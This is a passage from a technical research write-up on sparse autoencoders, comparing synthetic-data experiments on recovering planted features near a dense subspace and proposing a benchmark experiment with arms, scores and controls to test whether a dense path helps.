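The closest published experiment is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained TopK autoencoders without a dense path on synthetic data with 100 features planted in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each sample was the sum of 8 features with equal coefficients.

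Each of the 20 features in the plane fires on only 8 percent of samples, so none is dense by the usual threshold. But at least one of them is active in roughly five out of six samples, so the plane is close to a dense subspace. If all the planted features have the same length, each direction in the plane also has about five times the variance of a direction outside it.

The autoencoders recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, with nearly the same atoms in every training run. They did much worse on the 20 features in the plane, whose atoms reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs found the shared subspace but learned different axes within it. A separate procedure, which clustered samples with a single active unstable latent, recovered some of the planted directions in the plane.

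Sparsity gives little reason to prefer the planted directions here. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails, and two latents with suitable coefficients can reproduce the sum of any number of planted features in the plane. The failure to recover the 20 features therefore reflects the data more than the autoencoder.

However, free choice of axes may not explain the whole result. Gerasimov and colleagues normally count two atoms as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which means they are within about 45 degrees of each other. If they used that threshold here, four latents spaced 90 degrees apart in the plane would match every direction in it. A reappearance rate of a quarter would then suggest that many of the unstable latents were not purely in the plane, or that some runs covered only part of it.

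The near-perfect recovery of the other 80 features bears more directly on the value of a dense path. It shows that a low-dimensional subspace can be present on most samples without distorting the remaining atoms, even in a purely sparse autoencoder. But the test was easy in two respects. The plane held only about a quarter of the total variance, whereas the first principal component alone held 70 percent or more in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined. The plane also added almost nothing to the number of active latents needed, since two latents can represent anything in it and the planted features already used 1.6 on average. A 24-dimensional subspace that takes up half of the active latents could harm the recovery of other features much more.

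The experiment also concerns a different kind of subspace from the one that dense latents span in language models. In GPT-2, the unstable latents that motivated the experiment fire on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, less often than the stable ones.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested what happens when active latents become scarce. They generated activations from known subspaces of several dimensions and counted how many TopK atoms accounted for 90 percent of the reconstruction's squared length within a subspace.

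| Dimension of the planted subspace | Atoms used, L0 of 64 | Atoms used, L0 of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 8 | about 8 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

Three of these counts are almost exactly twice the dimension. This agrees with the earlier prediction that an autoencoder with non-negative codes needs two latents for each signed coordinate. In the fourth case, the autoencoder split the 16-dimensional subspace among hundreds of atoms, and its reconstruction became worse.

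This indirectly supports a dense path, which uses no active latents. However, in the underlying model only a few subspaces are active at a time, and there is no separate always-on part. The counts also don't show how closely any atom matches a planted direction, or whether the splitting harmed other features.

A second test examined Dalili and Mahdavi's nuclear-norm penalty on their blocks of decoder directions. For blocks matched to one-dimensional features, the penalty lowered the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a matrix uses, from 7.1 to 4.2. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features kept an effective rank of 7.9. The penalty preserved the large subspaces but left the small ones with about four times as many dimensions as they needed. A dense path that used the same penalty to choose its rank might also keep spare dimensions, which could absorb frequent features.

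The 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* tests a hybrid of a sparse autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, whose encoder is random rather than deterministic. Its synthetic data lie on a union of low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved versions of subspaces. The hybrid estimated the manifolds' dimensions accurately and produced sparser codes without worse reconstruction. However, each sample lies on one of the manifolds, whereas a dense subspace would add a component to every sample. The reported results also concern only dimensions and sparsity, so they provide little evidence about whether a dense path helps recover individual atoms.

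### Failures that a dense path could not repair

Several other experiments plant only sparse features, with no always-on component that varies between samples. The table compares them with the tests already described.

| Source | Planted features | Dimensions | Active per sample | Highest firing rate of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 40% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.6% |
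| Korznikov and colleagues, varied frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 100 | 32 | 8 | 8% |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | 0.07% |

The last row refers to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), which compares TopK with a training method that assigns latents to groups with different target firing frequencies. The method adjusts the encoder's biases until each group fires at about its target frequency. It recovered nearly all 4,096 features from 100,000 samples, in which each feature occurred only about 73 times. An autoencoder without a dense path can therefore recover almost all features at 32 features per dimension if very few are active at once.

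*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that sparse autoencoders generally do not fully recover the planted features in synthetic data unless those features are extremely sparse. Reweighting the reconstruction loss improved reconstruction of the planted features when they were less sparse. These results fit the view that frequently active content is hard for a sparse autoencoder, but they do not isolate the effect of a few directions that are always active.

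When Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic data with equally frequent features, TopK recovered the features but BatchTopK failed to. The data contained no dense subspace, so one can't explain the difference. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to TopK's fixed limit on active latents in every sample, which leaves training less room to find other representations. Poor recovery in a language model is therefore not by itself evidence of a dense subspace.

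Their data also show that a dense path could improve reconstruction without helping the autoencoder learn any more features. Because the features are equally frequent and point in random directions, the variance is spread almost evenly over the 100 dimensions. BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of it. Suppose we add a rank-24 path that reproduces 24 of the dimensions exactly, leave the codes unchanged and remove the atoms' components in those dimensions. If the original error was also spread evenly, the path removes 24 percent of the error, and explained variance rises to about 75 percent.

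## What would a synthetic test with a planted dense subspace have to measure?

SynthSAEBench already generates sparse codes, so the missing experiment needs one more term in the generator for the dense subspace, along with suitable controls and scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed the toolkit so that users can change any part of the synthetic model. The design below follows from the theory in the earlier sections, and its numbers are predictions.

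### The generator

Each activation is

x = Ds + b + Uv

where D holds the benchmark's 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, s is a code with 34 non-zeros on average, and b is the constant bias. U has r perpendicular columns of length one in random directions, and v holds r new coefficients for every sample. The experimenter should reuse the same sparse samples with every version of the dense part, so that any difference between data sets comes from Uv. The dense axes shouldn't count as planted features, because the data may not determine them.

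The benchmark's activations have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so the sparse part has a total variance of a little under 800, or about 1 per dimension. If a dense part of rank 24 makes up half of all the variance, each dense coefficient has a standard deviation of about 5.7, compared with a strength between 4 and 5 for a typical active feature.

| Setting | Standard value | Variations | Why it matters |
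|---|---|---|---|
| Rank r | 24 | 0, 1, 100 | Sets how many latents the subspace needs and how much of each atom a dense path removes |
| Dense share of variance | 50% | 3%, 25%, 90% | Sets how many active latents the subspace takes and whether principal component analysis finds it |
| Overlap of atoms with the subspace | Random | One atom in ten has 50% or 75% of its squared length inside | Sets how much of an atom becomes unidentifiable |
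| Dense coefficients | Gaussian, equal variances | Gaussian, unequal variances; rare spikes | Decides whether the axes are identifiable and whether the part is really dense |
| Correlation with the codes | None | Linear dependence on one atom in ten | Breaks the assumption that would identify the full atoms |

The experimenter can plant an overlap h by setting an atom to √h·a + √(1 − h)·w, where a is a unit vector inside the subspace and w is a unit vector perpendicular to it.

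The spiked version imitates massive activations. Each dense coefficient is 40 on 2 percent of samples and 0 otherwise, which gives about the same variance as the standard Gaussian. Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, tokens with very large activations, 1.4 percent of the total, had 63 of their 64 active latents on atoms partly aligned with the first principal component, compared with about three for ordinary tokens. A dense path might therefore help with spikes even if it does nothing for a component that is present on every sample.

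In the correlated version, let v = v₀ + Gs, where v₀ is independent of the codes s. By the shift described earlier, the same data could have come from the atoms D + UG with uncorrelated dense coefficients, so no method can identify the atoms the experimenter planted from the data alone. This version can still test the regression that restores an atom's missing component. If G shifts an atom by a vector of length one, the regression should return an atom with a cosine of about 0.71 to the planted one, even with unlimited data.

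### Where an effect should appear

A plain autoencoder with an L0 of 34 has exactly as many active latents as there are active features, so every dense coefficient it represents displaces a feature. The table gives a rough prediction for r = 24, assuming the autoencoder keeps the 34 largest coefficients of either kind.

| Dense share of variance | Standard deviation of a dense coefficient | Active latents used by the subspace | Active latents left for features |
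|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0 | Fewer than 1 | About 34 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 5 or 6 | 28 or 29 |
| 50% | 5.7 | About 11 | About 23 |
| 90% | 17 | About 19 | About 15 |

When the dense share is 3 percent, the autoencoder can treat the dense part as noise, so adding a dense path should make almost no difference. At 50 percent, about a third of the active features in a typical sample have no active latent, and the atoms should start to mix. A fair test of the claim therefore has to include the larger shares.

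### The arms

Every arm should start with a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature. The benchmark recommends 4,096, but an autoencoder that narrow mixes features even without a dense part. TopK is safer than BatchTopK, which Korznikov and colleagues found could miss nearly all the planted features in purely sparse data. Missing that many features would hide any effect of the dense subspace.

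| Arm | Why the test needs it |
|---|---|
| Plain, L0 of 34 | Gives the usual comparison at equal sparsity |
| Plain, L0 of 58, with 48 more latents | Shows whether 24 extra active latents do as well as a dense path |
| Top 24 principal components removed before training and added back afterwards | Shows whether the path has to be trained |
| Random 24-dimensional subspace removed and added back | Shows what passing on any 24 numbers achieves |
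| Trained path of rank 24 | Tests the claim itself |
| Trained path of rank 12 | Shows the cost of leaving half the subspace to the sparse code |
| Trained path of rank 48 | Shows what spare rank absorbs |
| True subspace removed and added back | Shows the best that a path could do if it found the subspace |

The plain arm with an L0 of 58 needs 48 more latents because the subspace takes an antipodal pair for each of its 24 dimensions. This slightly favors the plain autoencoder, since a rank-24 path has only as many weights as 24 latents. But more active latents can also do harm. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80 in GPT-2, the share of latents that almost never reappeared in other training runs rose from 5.3 to 11.8 percent. Running the L0-58 arm on data without a dense part would show how much harm the extra latents do by themselves.

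The arm that uses principal component analysis should work well when the dense share is 50 percent, because each dense direction then has a variance of about 32, compared with about 6 for the most frequent planted feature. At 3 percent, a dense direction adds a variance of only about 1, so the analysis would select frequent features before the dense directions.

The arm with a random subspace has a precedent in Delisle and Tan's work on DINOv2, a vision model. Their plain autoencoder left 34.3 percent of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. Routing the first component around the sparse code reduced this to 33.3 percent, whereas routing a random direction around it left 34.4 percent unexplained.

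Two more runs on the standard data would help explain a positive result. The first adds an l1 penalty to the plain autoencoder, because Delisle and Tan found that such a penalty can make important latents reproducible without a dense path. If the penalty closes the gap, the dense path was mainly compensating for a weakness of TopK. The second starts the plain autoencoder from the planted atoms and the correct antipodal pairs. If it drifts away from them during training, the problem is the training objective, but if it stays, the difficulty is finding the solution.

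With the 12 data sets in the settings table, eight arms and five seeds, the main experiment takes at most 480 training runs. If a run with 16,384 latents takes four times as long as the benchmark's 15 to 20 minutes, 480 runs would take 480 to 640 hours on one H100.

### Scoring the atoms

An orthogonal dense path unavoidably removes a component from each atom, which lowers its score on the ordinary mean correlation coefficient (MCC). By the earlier formula, the best cosine for a random atom is about 0.984 with m = 768 and r = 24, whereas a plain autoencoder with enough latents could in principle score 1. A perfect dense path would therefore score lower on ordinary MCC than a perfect plain autoencoder.

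The remedy is to score the atoms twice. After computing the ordinary MCC, the experimenter multiplies both the planted and learned atoms by I − UU', rescales them to length one, and matches them again. Every arm must use the true U, because using learned subspaces would score each arm by a different standard. Rambhatla and colleagues also scored only what the data determine. In a version of their problem where the sparse part fills whole columns, they counted a solution as correct if it recovered the column space of the low-rank part and identified which columns the sparse part filled.

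The table gives the best scores an orthogonal path could reach, assuming the sparse code does everything else perfectly and any spare rank points in random directions.

| Planted rank | Path rank | Overlap | Ordinary MCC | Projected MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Random | 0.999 | 1 |
| 24 | 12 | Random | 0.992 | 1 |
| 24 | 24 | Random | 0.984 | 1 |
| 24 | 48 | Random | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| 100 | 100 | Random | 0.933 | 1 |
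| 24 | 24 | 50% for one atom in ten | 0.956 | 1 |
| 24 | 24 | 75% for one atom in ten | 0.936 | 1 |

Under the ordinary score, a rank-12 path would be the best choice for a 24-dimensional subspace. The projected score removes this bias and still penalises the extra directions of the rank-48 path.

Random atoms are a weak test of the lost component. Delisle and Tan give the distribution of a random atom's squared overlap with one direction. Extended to 24 directions, it has a mean of 0.031 and a standard deviation of 0.009, so even the most affected of 16,384 random atoms should keep a cosine of about 0.96. The planted overlaps are a much harder test, since an atom with 75 percent of its squared length inside the subspace can't have a cosine above 0.5 before projection.

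Projecting out the dense subspace can also expose a failure of the plain autoencoder, in which several atoms point partly along a dense direction and their other components cancel. If each atom is 60 degrees from the dense direction, 87 percent of its length lies outside the subspace, and this remainder matches no planted atom. If a latent lies almost entirely inside the subspace, its remainder is meaningless, so the experimenter should drop it before matching, as Delisle and Tan did when less than 1 percent of an atom's length was left.

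Averages over 16,384 atoms would hide the loss of a few frequent ones, so the results should also be split by firing rate and by overlap.

### Scoring the subspace, the firings and the error

Principal angles measure how well a learned subspace matches the true one. If the columns of Û and U are orthonormal bases of the learned and true subspaces, the singular values of Û'U are the cosines of these angles. Delisle and Tan average the squared cosines and compare the result with its expected value for random subspaces, which is the larger of the two dimensions divided by the ambient dimension m. For two 24-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions, this is 0.031. The comparison matters for larger subspaces because their expected score by chance is higher. In GPT-2, sets of latents spanning about 455 dimensions scored 0.683 between runs, compared with 0.592 expected by chance.

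The average squared cosine can be 1 even when the ranks differ. If the true subspace has rank r = 24, a 12-dimensional path inside it scores 1, and so does a 48-dimensional path that contains it. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by r gives the share of the true subspace that the path covers, 0.5 for the smaller path and 1 for the larger. Dividing the sum by the path's own rank gives the share of the path that lies in the true subspace, 1 for the smaller path and 0.5 for the larger. For a plain autoencoder, the learned subspace can be taken as the span of the latents active on more than 10 percent of samples, the threshold used by Sun and colleagues.

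F1 should use the pairs of latents and features from the projected matching, and each arm needs several values of L0 because F1 depends on it. Logistic regression again gives a ceiling. A classifier can ignore the dense part by giving no weight to 24 of the 768 dimensions, so the ceiling should hardly drop for random atoms. If an autoencoder's F1 falls sharply when the experimenter adds the dense part, the autoencoder has failed to extract information that is still there.

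The test should report reconstruction error separately inside and outside the true subspace. If the dense part accounts for 90 percent of the variance, a model that copies it exactly explains 97 percent of the total even if its sparse code leaves 30 percent of the rest unexplained.

### The control without a dense part

When r = 0, a dense path can absorb only sparse features. Based on their base rates, the benchmark's 24 most frequent features account for roughly 3 of the 34 active features on an average sample and about 9 percent of the variance. A rank-24 path that absorbed them would improve reconstruction, free about three active latents, and eliminate most of the dense latents.

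The control would show how much of the 84 percent reduction in dense latents that Deng and colleagues reported could occur without any dense subspace. The control has no true U to project out, so ordinary MCC is the only atom score. The most informative measure is how many of the 15 or so features that fire more than 10 percent of the time still have a latent with a cosine of, say, at least 0.9. If the plain autoencoder recovers 14 of them and the one with a dense path recovers 2, the path has removed features that belong in the dictionary.

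### What the results would mean

Unless otherwise noted in the table, "better" means that projected MCC is higher by more than the variation between seeds, on data with a dense share of at least 50 percent.

| Result | Meaning for the claim that a dense path helps |
|---|---|
| The rank-24 path is better than both plain arms, and has no advantage in the control | The claim holds for these data |
| The path is better than the plain arm with an L0 of 34, but not the one with 58 | The gain comes from extra active capacity, which more latents could supply |
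| The path raises ordinary MCC by as much in the control | The gain has nothing to do with a dense subspace |
| Removing principal components works as well as the trained path | Separating the dense part helps, but training the path adds nothing |
| Removing the true subspace is better than the trained path | The idea is sound, but training doesn't find the right subspace |
| Removing the true subspace is no better than the plain arm with an L0 of 58 | The claim fails, because even a perfect estimate of the subspace doesn't help |
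| Explained variance rises, but projected MCC does not | The path improves reconstruction only |
| The path is better with spiked coefficients, but not with Gaussian ones | The path helps with rare, very large values, and density is not the cause |

Ordinary MCC can fall while projected MCC rises. With random atoms, an orthogonal rank-24 path should lower ordinary MCC to about 0.984. A much larger fall, with projected MCC near 1, would mean that the path estimates the dense coefficients with an oblique projection and shifts the atoms along the subspace. The codes and the part of each atom outside the subspace would still be usable, but anyone steering a model along those atoms would first have to restore the missing components.
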